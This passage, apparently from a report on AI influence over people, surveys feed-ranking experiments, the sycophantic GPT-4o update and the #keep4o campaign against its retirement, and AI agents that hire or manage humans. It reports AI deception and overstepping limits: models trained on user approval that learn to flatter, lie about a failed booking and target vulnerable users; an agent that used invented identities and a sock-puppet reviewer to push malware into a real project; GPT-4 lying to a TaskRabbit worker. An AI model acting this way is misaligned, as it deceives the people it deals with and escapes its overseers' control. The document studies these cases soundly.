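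After ten days, people who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party than a control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The team estimates that feelings between American parties normally take about three years to change this much. This is the clearest evidence that whoever ranks a feed can shift people's feelings in a chosen direction, at least by a small amount.

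The second team tested the algorithm that X itself had designed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid active American users to keep either the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. A coin toss, in effect, decided which feed each person got, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the team could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. These are some of the differences between people who switched and people who didn't, in percentage points:

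| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Using X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Giving priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calling the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Holding a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following any conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

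Chance is an unlikely explanation for the differences in the left-hand column, but it could easily explain all of those in the right-hand column. On a combined measure of political attitudes, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. That is about three and a half times the effect of the ChatGPT-like assistant that slipped in arguments about basic income over eight weeks, though the two studies measured different attitudes. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

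The algorithm changed what people saw more than it changed their opinions. Posts from news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed but 11% of the ranked one. Ranking raised the share of posts from political activists from 22% to 27%, and it boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones.

The experiment can't show whether anyone at X intended this. A system that only predicts likes and replies would also favour conservatives if their posts attracted more of both. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a similar tilt after Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. An operator that wanted the opposite result would have to change the algorithm, and nobody has tested how well that would work.

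### Why switching the algorithm off doesn't undo its effects

The results on X suggest that if a feed changes someone's opinions, removing the feed may not change them back. People who switched to the ranked feed saw more posts by conservative activists and began to follow some of those activists, whose posts would then also appear in the chronological feed. By the end of the experiment, these users' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

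Users who had been on the ranked feed for years before the experiment had probably already followed the accounts it recommended, so they kept seeing many of the same people after the researchers switched the algorithm off. People can also keep an opinion after they stop seeing the posts that led them to it.

The 2020 studies tested what happens when long-standing users of Facebook and Instagram lose the algorithm, so they are only weak evidence about how it affected those users when they first encountered it. Experiments in which people stopped using a platform are consistent with this explanation, since stopping also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. The four-week break from Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In the 2020 experiment, people who left reported somewhat less support for Trump at the election, but the result missed the threshold for statistical significance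 that the researchers had set in advance.

The lopsided results on X may also reflect differences between the two groups of users. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news than those who had kept the default. The results held when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but the groups may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how much they like to control what they read. To rule this out, researchers would have to give a ranked feed to new users at random, wait a few years, and then take it away from half of them.

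### Would a feed learn to change its users?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks feeds may change people because that is an efficient way to get clicks. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he writes that a system built to get more clicks can either learn what people like or change people so that what they like is easier to predict. Russell suggests that people with extreme political views may be more predictable, so a system could increase its clicks by making its users more extreme, even without any understanding of politics or of the fact that people have minds.

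Suppose a user will see 100 posts. If the system always shows her what she likes now, she clicks on 20 of them. It could instead begin with 30 angrier posts that interest her less, and she clicks on only three of those. But these posts change her tastes, and she then clicks on 40% of the remaining 70, which adds 28 clicks. The total is 31, so the system gets more clicks by changing her tastes.

Only a system that plans ahead would find the second strategy. One that maximises clicks on each post separately would never show her the angrier posts, because they get fewer clicks at first. X's published formula mostly works post by post, scoring each one by the reactions that post itself is likely to get. But if engineers test many versions of an algorithm for months and keep the one that brings people back most often, they may unintentionally pick one that changes users' tastes, even though no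 part of the system planned this. Training chatbots on users' approval can create a similar incentive.

Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh showed in simulations that a simple system that learns by trial and error can learn to polarise users early on to get more clicks later. Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2022) developed a method to detect and prevent such manipulation. It learns from past data how users' preferences change in response to what they see. It then predicts how a new algorithm would change them, and penalises the algorithm if it pushes preferences too far from where they would have gone under a feed that the designers consider safe. In simulations, this prevented most of the manipulation while the system still got plenty of engagement.

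This work proves that the incentive exists, but not how strongly real people would respond, because the researchers decided how easily the simulated users would change their minds. It also leaves open which changes count as harmful, and somebody has to decide that before a system can penalise them. People's tastes change all the time, and someone who comes to love jazz because a feed kept recommending it may be grateful.

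### Are people hard to fool?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to influence than most of us think. If listening to others had usually led people to believe harmful lies, he reasons, they would have evolved to stop listening. Communication can only have lasted because people are reasonably good at deciding what to believe. They compare a new claim with what they already know, and they consider the speaker's competence and possible reasons to mislead them. When they aren't sure, they tend to keep their old opinion.

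Mercier uses the history of propaganda to support this. Nazi propaganda worked best where antisemitism was already common, and did little or even backfired elsewhere. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed many American field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom people chose in general elections. Mercier also thinks that many false beliefs have few consequences. Of the many Americans who said they believed that a Washington pizzeria was holding children captive, only one went there with a gun to free them, while others left bad reviews.

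Most of the results in this section look like what Mercier would expect. The effects were small, and on X the algorithm's effects seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, who were apparently already receptive, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

But a feed can influence people without fooling them. Mercier's mechanisms help a reader question only the claims she sees. An operator could show one user ten accurate reports of crimes by immigrants and another user ten accurate reports of immigrants starting businesses. Their opinions could move apart without either of them believing anything false. Recent experiments also cast some doubt on Mercier's view of lies. In the contest between AI and expert human persuaders, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, perhaps because few people know enough about a policy to notice a wrong figure.

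Russell's and Mercier's arguments are also partly compatible, because Russell's is about why a system would try to change its users and Mercier's is about how far it could succeed. A feed might keep trying and achieve very little. They disagree about whether many small changes add up. Mercier would expect people to resist more as the claims move further from what they already believe, while Russell worries about a system that changes people's beliefs so gradually that each step seems reasonable.

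### Years of steering

The published experiments are too short to show whether the effect on beliefs keeps growing. Seven weeks of X's algorithm moved political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations. If every further seven weeks added the same amount, people would move by about 1.8 standard deviations in two years, enough to take someone from the middle of the political range to near one end. If the algorithm instead persuades all the receptive people in the first few weeks, the effect would still be 0.12 after two years.

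Experiments on individuals can also miss changes that affect a whole society. If everyone's feed rewards insults, politicians may start to insult each other more, and newspapers will report the insults to people who don't use social media. A researcher who changes the feeds of a few thousand people can't see this effect, because the control group lives in the same society.

A capable AI in charge of a feed could learn much faster than outside researchers. No university can afford the millions of participants needed to detect a 0.1 percentage point shift in a vote, but a platform with a billion users could run more than a hundred such experiments at once. The AI would have trouble measuring the results, because it can see what people click on but not how they vote. It could survey people or look for signs in what they write, but either would be less precise than seeing their votes.

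A superintelligence running a feed would also have opponents. Users can leave, rival platforms can offer a different feed, and outside researchers have twice measured X's influence without the company's permission. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal documents. These checks have worked slowly even against companies that were mainly trying to sell advertising, and an operator that wanted to hide a political aim would presumably make smaller changes than X did.

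No experiment has tested a feed that a capable system ran for years with a political aim. The 2020 studies lasted three months and tested algorithms built for engagement. Piccardi's team did try to shift people in a chosen direction, but only for ten days and through a browser extension. The existing evidence gives a rough idea of how feeds now affect people as a side effect of being designed to hold attention. We don't know how much further a system could move people if it tried to and had several years.

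## Chatbots that users grow attached to: GPT-4o and AI companions

Unlike a social media feed, which can only choose among posts that other people have written, a chatbot writes its own replies to one person and can keep the conversation going for months, so people may come to care about it. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

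### The update that flattered everyone

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger, reinforced negative emotions and urged people to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

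By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers to prompts with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

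Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 80 for quality and 40 for approval, and a flattering one scores 70 and 60. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 72 to 68. At 40%, the flattering answer does, 66 to 64. The numbers are invented, but they show how a model can learn to flatter even if nobody rewards flattery directly and quality counts for more than approval.

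OpenAI believes the update weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the model's flattery. The update also changed how the model used more recent data and its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI thinks these changes may have contributed to the flattery. It has not published a test that separates the effects of these changes.

OpenAI's checks before the launch did not stop the update. Its automated tests looked good, but none of them tested specifically for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small group of users had tried the new version and liked it, so OpenAI released it. That trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured much the same approval that the training had increased. A user whose bad business plan is praised has no reason to press thumbs-down until they learn that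 the plan is bad. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised that problems with a model's personality could block a release even when users seem happy.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Half a year earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on user approval can produce much worse behaviour than flattery. They took a small open model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

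Within a few rounds, the model learned to do whatever earned good ratings. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs and agreed with political opinions, however extreme. When a booking tool failed, it told users it had booked their ticket, because they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it.

In the therapy conversations, the team then made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement, while the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The model learned to identify the 2% using background information about users' character, and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. A company that checked the model's average behaviour would probably have missed the problem.

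The remedies Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking task this led the model to stop lying about the ticket and instead talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

Williams and colleagues tested the model only on simulated users, whose reactions they decided in advance. Their experiment shows that a model can learn to single out vulnerable people without anyone intending it, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in commercial products.

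In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) later looked for the same incentive in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They searched for exchanges that might leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

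In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Users who rate conversations may not be typical, but training on their ratings would push a model in the wrong direction, as in the simulation. Sharma and colleagues did not find that Claude had learned to target vulnerable people.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

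On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours. One student told Sam Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

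In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X from that period with the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Many users were also angry that OpenAI had given them no choice. Lai argues that this anger turned private grief into a collective protest about users' rights. The posts fit that explanation but can't prove it, since someone who complains about losing a choice is likely to mention rights anyway.

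The conflict continued after GPT-4o's return. In September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o two weeks later, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The #keep4o movement called this a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). Some users tried to build their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

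OpenAI went ahead and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, but developers could still use it in their own software. Wu found 61,846 original #keep4o posts on X between August 2025 and March 2026.

### Four weeks with a companion

The protest posts come from people upset enough to write them, so they can't show how attached a typical user becomes. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues at AISI and the University of Oxford tested attachment in a more ordinary group. Their study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

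The team made five versions of one open model by adjusting its internal activity while it generated text. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a friendly interest in the user, while the coldest behaved like a formal tool. Each participant got one version at random. Half discussed personal and emotional subjects, and the rest debated British politics. The table compares the two companion-like versions with the two tool-like ones. Its figures are averages over the month unless a particular conversation is specified.

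| Measure, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Companion-like minus tool-like, in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| How helpful the AI was | +0.2 (could easily be chance) |
| Feeling that the AI understood them | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future, at the end | +5.8 |

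People enjoyed the companion-like versions less as the weeks went by, but became sadder about parting from them. Sadness rose by about two points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, so it may partly be because participants were about to lose access. Excitement also fades in good human relationships, so growing attachment with less enjoyment need not be a bad sign by itself. But people in good relationships usually come to feel better understood, and these participants came to feel less understood.

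At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, yet 44% did it. Those who said goodbye had reported more sadness about parting than those who left immediately, 66 points compared with 36.

Some people who said goodbye may just have been polite. In a separate group that had talked to the AI only once, the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high. This suggests that a month of contact matters, though the researchers hadn't assigned people to the two groups at random. Companion-like versions got no more goodbyes on average than tool-like ones. The moderately warm version got the most, but the coldest also got many, and 16% of the people who said goodbye to it felt worse about it afterwards. The goodbyes are reasonable evidence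 that people get attached to an AI they talk to every day, but poor evidence that a warm personality causes the attachment. The sadness ratings are better evidence of that.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they treat as a warning sign of dependence. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. They estimate that one extra person would develop it for every 11 who had emotional conversations with a companion-like AI instead of political ones with a tool-like AI. The method counts even small changes, so some of the 23% probably gave slightly different ratings from week to week. The difference between the randomly assigned groups is more convincing than the 23% figure.

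*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes these results as addiction-like. But a review of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots concluded that they fall short of showing either true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction (reported in Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*). People with an addiction typically continue despite serious harm, and a participant who is a little sadder after three weeks has not reached that point.

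More warmth did not always produce more attachment. The warmest version put people off, and the moderately warm one had the strongest effects. In ratings of 100 models from 2023 to 2025, newer ones behaved more like companions, and the typical 2025 model was already fairly close to the moderately warm version. Developers may have caused this shift by following users' preferences. A developer who asked people after one conversation would find the warm versions 11 points more engaging, but most of that advantage disappears within a month.

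### Do companions make people lonelier?

In Kirk and colleagues' study, 33% of the participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the year before the experiment. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Only 5% had used an app made for companionship, while many more had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. The sample matched the British population in age, sex and ethnicity, but it came from an online survey panel, whose members may use AI more than other people do.

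People who use chatbots heavily also tend to be lonelier. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues found this in 2025 when they followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. But the participants chose how much to use it, so this is only a correlation. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or lonely people may turn to chatbots. Something else, such as moving to a new city, may also increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

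Experiments can separate these explanations, and their results so far depend on what people do and for how long. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in 2024 that a short conversation with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. Kirk and colleagues, however, found that a companion-like personality had no clear effect on loneliness and social connection over four weeks. Companions may therefore comfort people briefly without making them less lonely in the long run.

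In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, and the difference remained two weeks after they went back to AI. They also met more people in person, partly because they asked others for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to ChatGPT.

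This is causal evidence, though the effect was small and the result for the first two weeks was not very strong statistically (p = 0.03). The evidence also has little to do with companionship, since 84% of participants mainly used AI to get work done. An AI could therefore make people somewhat more isolated just by being easier to ask than a colleague, even if they don't treat it as a companion.

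### Attachment, obedience and self-sacrifice

Step 3 of Hinton's argument requires an AI to get people to do things for it. Attachment and obedience are separate, since someone can love a chatbot and still ignore its advice, or obey a satellite navigation system without feeling anything for it. Even a person who does follow a chatbot's advice isn't acting against her own interests if the advice is good.

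There is good evidence that users grow attached to chatbots. Besides the protests and goodbyes, some users grieve when a company changes their companion's personality, as Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues*. We don't yet know how many people form bonds strong enough to affect their lives.

People also often do what an AI suggests. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which 86% of participants followed Claude's advice, and few acknowledged that it had played a part in their decision. But *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few participants adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. Neither result depends on attachment, and accepting well-argued advice may simply be sensible.

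Companion apps sometimes push harder to keep users talking. In 2025 De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 real farewells on popular apps and found that around two in five replies tried to stop the user from leaving, for example through guilt. In experiments, such replies greatly increased how much people wrote after saying goodbye, though people stayed mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Keeping someone in a chat for a few more minutes is a very modest form of control.

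The best test would be whether people who are attached to an AI do more of what it asks. Kirk and colleagues collected data that could help answer this. Participants also talked to the AI every week about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity, but the team left those results for a separate paper. Short conversations with an AI can already get strangers to sign petitions, so attachment may not be necessary for small requests.

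There is some evidence that AI can lead people to act against their own interests. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised experiment with 233 people and found that AI designed to manipulate participants could steer them towards harmful choices about money and personal conflicts. The experiment tested deliberate manipulation rather than the effects of a long relationship with an AI.

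In the real conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A few called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions, though some may have been role-playing. The most serious cases are deaths of young users, which have led to lawsuits against AI companies. These cases suggest that an AI can be dangerous to a vulnerable person, but they can't show how often this happens or what would have happened without the AI.

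None of these people were serving a goal of the AI's own. There is no good evidence yet that attachment would make someone take a serious risk for an AI, such as breaking the law or giving up a job.

### A campaign without a plan

Users defended GPT-4o and kept it in ChatGPT for six more months. An AI trying to avoid being switched off would have wanted them to do this, but as far as anyone knows, GPT-4o had no plan to make them do it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who warned that users' attachment is itself a safety problem, because they may oppose retiring a model that should be retired.

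Ordinary competition could make the problem worse. If companies keep the models that users like most, they will tend to end up with models that are hard to retire, even if none has a goal of surviving. An AI that did have such a goal could also tell its users whom to write to and when.

Sceptics can reply that very few people campaigned, and that they lost. The 1,482 posts that Lai studied came from 381 accounts. By January 2026 almost everyone had moved to newer models, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o with two weeks' notice. On this view, the episode shows that a company can switch off even an AI that users love.

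The 0.1% figure somewhat understates how many people cared. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so if OpenAI meant 0.1% of them, about 800,000 people were choosing GPT-4o every day. Normally, only paying customers could choose it. If one user in 20 paid, about 2% of paying users were choosing it each day. The campaign also had some lasting influence, since OpenAI says that users' feedback shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

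But the sceptics are right about the outcome. The attached users did not control the servers, and at least some people at OpenAI felt no affection for the model. Wu quotes a member of the company's technical staff who wrote of GPT-4o in November 2025, "I hope it dies soon". The result might have been different if the people in charge had been attached to the model, as the officials in *AI 2027* might be to Agent-5.

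Users who tried to rebuild GPT-4o could only imitate it, because OpenAI had not published the model's files. With those files, they could have kept running the original on rented computers even after OpenAI retired it.

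## AI agents that deceive, hire and direct people

AI agents are models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Unlike GPT-4o, which had no plan to make its users campaign for it, agents do make plans, and in 2026 some of those plans involved people.

### An agent that invented a supporter

In July 2026 AISI was testing how well AI models could break into simulated computer networks. Each agent had to solve a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 test runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

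In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that infecting myNetwork, a real, free network-scanning tool, would give access to a computer in the test. Anyone can propose a change to myNetwork's code, but the project's maintainer must accept it before it takes effect. The agent opened an account under a human-sounding name and proposed a change that looked like a fix for a crash but contained malicious code. It also emailed the maintainer and another developer under invented identities. This was social engineering, which means tricking or pressuring a person into giving access or approval that they should refuse.

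Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the proposal while looking through software projects to improve his portfolio (CybersecAsia, 2026). He warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent denied it, altered the code to look harmless, and kept urging the maintainer to accept it. It then used a second account it had created to pose as another user who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. A summary of the agent's reasoning, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows that it planned to wait a few minutes before posting so that the support would look independent.

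According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), Demir didn't realise he was arguing with an AI, and he began to doubt his conclusion after two accounts disagreed with him. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Claude to help assess it, and became sure he had been right. The maintainer refused the change. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

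### How much the test conditions matter

The agents ran with fewer restraints than usual. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, opened up internet access and not told the agents to leave real people alone, and nobody was watching the runs live. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the intended limits. Willison isn't surprised that agents attacked real targets under these conditions.

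But open internet access only makes it possible for an agent to deceive a stranger, and nobody had told this agent to do so. Faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation either, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. These figures are weak evidence of how often either model would do this in ordinary use. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

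AISI also doesn't know whether the agent understood that the people were real. Its written reasoning suggests in some places that it did, and in others that it thought they were part of the test. If it thought Demir was a character in an exercise, its lying would be more like bluffing in a game, which is less worrying as evidence of its character but just as dangerous for Demir. An AI that can't tell a test from the real world may harm real people without realising it.

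On either reading, the agent deceived people because this seemed to help with its task. Bostrom's instrumental convergence predicts such behaviour, though he was thinking of much larger goals. AISI found no sign that the agent had any goal beyond solving the challenge, and none of the agents tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems. An AI like Sable would need an aim that lasts for years and continues after any one task ends.

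The deception also failed, though AISI writes that it nearly succeeded in several cases. The agent's invented reviewer did make Demir doubt himself. Demir could settle the question by running the code, so the tactic would probably have worked better on a question of judgement, such as whether a colleague is trustworthy.

### From TaskRabbit to RentAHuman

An AI can also pay people to help it. The best-known early example comes from tests that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, ran on GPT-4 before the model's release in March 2023. ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 could gather resources and keep itself running. In one test, the model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs.

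The worker asked GPT-4, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had asked the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It told the worker it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

GPT-4 came up with the lie, but a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for it, because the model couldn't use a browser. ARC concluded that GPT-4 was ineffective at surviving and spreading by itself. The worker had been willing to do the job before hearing the lie, and GPT-4 needed a false story only because TaskRabbit's customers are normally people.

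On RentAHuman, workers expect to be hired by software. They list their skills and hourly rates, and AI agents can search the list, offer tasks and pay. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* quotes the line "AI needs your body" from the site's homepage. Programmers Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani built the site in a day and a half and launched it on 1 February 2026.

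Within two weeks the site reported 539,000 registered workers. On 20 February Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, counted 303 public listings with places for 12,049 workers, or roughly one place for every 45 registered workers. The median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings paid less than $10. About a third of the listings came in through software rather than the website. People may still have directed some of those, and an agent using a browser would have looked like a person.

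The tasks posted through software included:

- photographing a glacier and recording the exact location
- phoning a public library and reporting the answers, apparently to a program
- delivering an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time
- designing a shell for a robot, for $90, in a listing that explained "I need a body"

Few of these listings led to paid work. Requesters had filled fewer than 3% of the places, although the site had received tens of thousands of applications. One of the two researchers applied for a task and followed an Instagram page as the listing required, but was never accepted or paid. A reporter who spent two days on the site also earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

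By the end of May the market was still small. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 779 listings for real tasks, and requesters had cancelled just over half of them. Only 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, under 20 different names. Two competing sites had one listing between them. Many people are willing to work for an AI, but few AIs are hiring, and many of the tasks may be publicity or experiments.

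YeckehZaare also noted that an employer without a body can't inspect the work in person. Almost half of the listings called for some action in the physical world, 37% for photographs as proof, and 31% for workers to verify their identity. A worker could still send an old photograph, and an AI that hired thousands of people would have to pay for checks or accept a lot of cheating.

Some people were also willing to consider dubious work. One February listing offered money for opening email accounts in bulk, a common first step in fraud, and drew 87 applications. Another offered $60 an hour to attend job interviews under another person's name. Applying is easy, and nobody knows how many applicants would have gone through with it. Still, the sums are small, and the applicants couldn't tell who was hiring. The site's data listed the requester as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including every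 one submitted through software.

RentAHuman says on its Y Combinator page that its current work includes collecting data for AI and robotics companies and helping to run a laundromat managed by an AI. Its founders expect AI to create more work for people. But data collected for a robotics company may also help to build machines that later do that work. In that case, people would be paid to bring about step 4 of Hinton's argument.

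### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, has had one run a business with permanent staff, which is harder than hiring someone for an afternoon. The company signed a three-year lease on a shop and told Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make a profit. It gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired the staff.

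Luna easily found people to work for it. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, it told candidates that it was an AI only when they pressed it, for example by asking it to turn on its camera. At a café in Stockholm, another of the company's agents advertised for a barista, read the applications, held telephone interviews and made an offer, all without help (Fortune, 2026). Software was now doing nearly everything that ARC's researchers had done for GPT-4.

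Managing the shop went less well. Luna forgot to schedule any staff for the opening day, according to SFist (2026). Thirteen days in, *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's website written in Luna's name, reported growing revenue and a new book club. After four months the shop had lost $62,000. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* lists misprinted mugs and $700 worth of prints of Luna's own art among its mistakes. Rent of $7,500 a month accounts for about $30,000 of the loss. If the shop kept losing money at that rate, the rest of the budget would last less than three months.

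In August, Luna became the first AI manager to dismiss a human employee, as far as Andon Labs knows. The man had been late for 17 of his 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it, and gave him warnings and extra training instead. Luna recommended dismissing him only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and consider whether he was still a good fit. People at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

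The Hustle reports that employees found their AI bosses "kind, but sometimes dumb", while workers quoted in Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* called the experience "nauseating and disgusting". Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their wages, so their pay didn't depend on Luna's success. The company also holds the lease. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises an AI as a person who can hire someone, so an AI would need a human or a company to sign for it.

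Andon Labs set out to find weaknesses, and Sonnet 4.6 was not the strongest model available by the time of the dismissal. A better model might remember its own rules and avoid ordering too many candles. But a misaligned AI would need to run a profitable business to fund itself, and being a pleasant employer doesn't do much to make a business profitable.

### Taking orders from an app

Far more people already take instructions from software on ride-hailing and delivery platforms. More than eight million people a month earned money through Uber in 2025. This software is built to serve the company's aims and has none of its own, but it shows how far people will follow a machine's instructions when paid to.

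A ride-hailing platform does four parts of a manager's job:

1. It assigns work. The app picks a nearby driver for each passenger and offers the trip. In the mid-2010s, Uber drivers had about 15 seconds to accept, usually without knowing the destination.
2. It sets the pay, and raises it at busy times and places to attract drivers.
3. It collects ratings from passengers. Uber's minimum average in some American cities was about 4.6 out of 5. A driver who got one star from every tenth passenger and five from the rest would average exactly 4.6.
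4. It can dismiss a driver by closing the account.

In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that people had played little more than a symbolic part in Uber's decisions to close some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, although companies say that people make the final decision to dismiss someone. A European Union directive now requires a person to make such decisions, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into law. Luna's employee had more protection than those drivers because people at Andon Labs reviewed his case.

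Uber drivers respond much more to pay they can count on than to hints about where they might earn more. Keith Chen and Michael Sheldon found in Uber's data that drivers stayed on the road longer when higher prices raised their earnings. Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark, who interviewed drivers and read their online forums for a 2016 study, found that many ignored the app's maps of high-paying areas because the higher price had often vanished by the time they arrived.

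Uber has also used psychology to keep drivers working. *The New York Times* reported in 2017 that when drivers tried to log off, the app told some of them how close they were to an earnings target that Uber had picked. This is closer to manipulation than to persuasion, since reaching a round number is not a good reason to keep driving.

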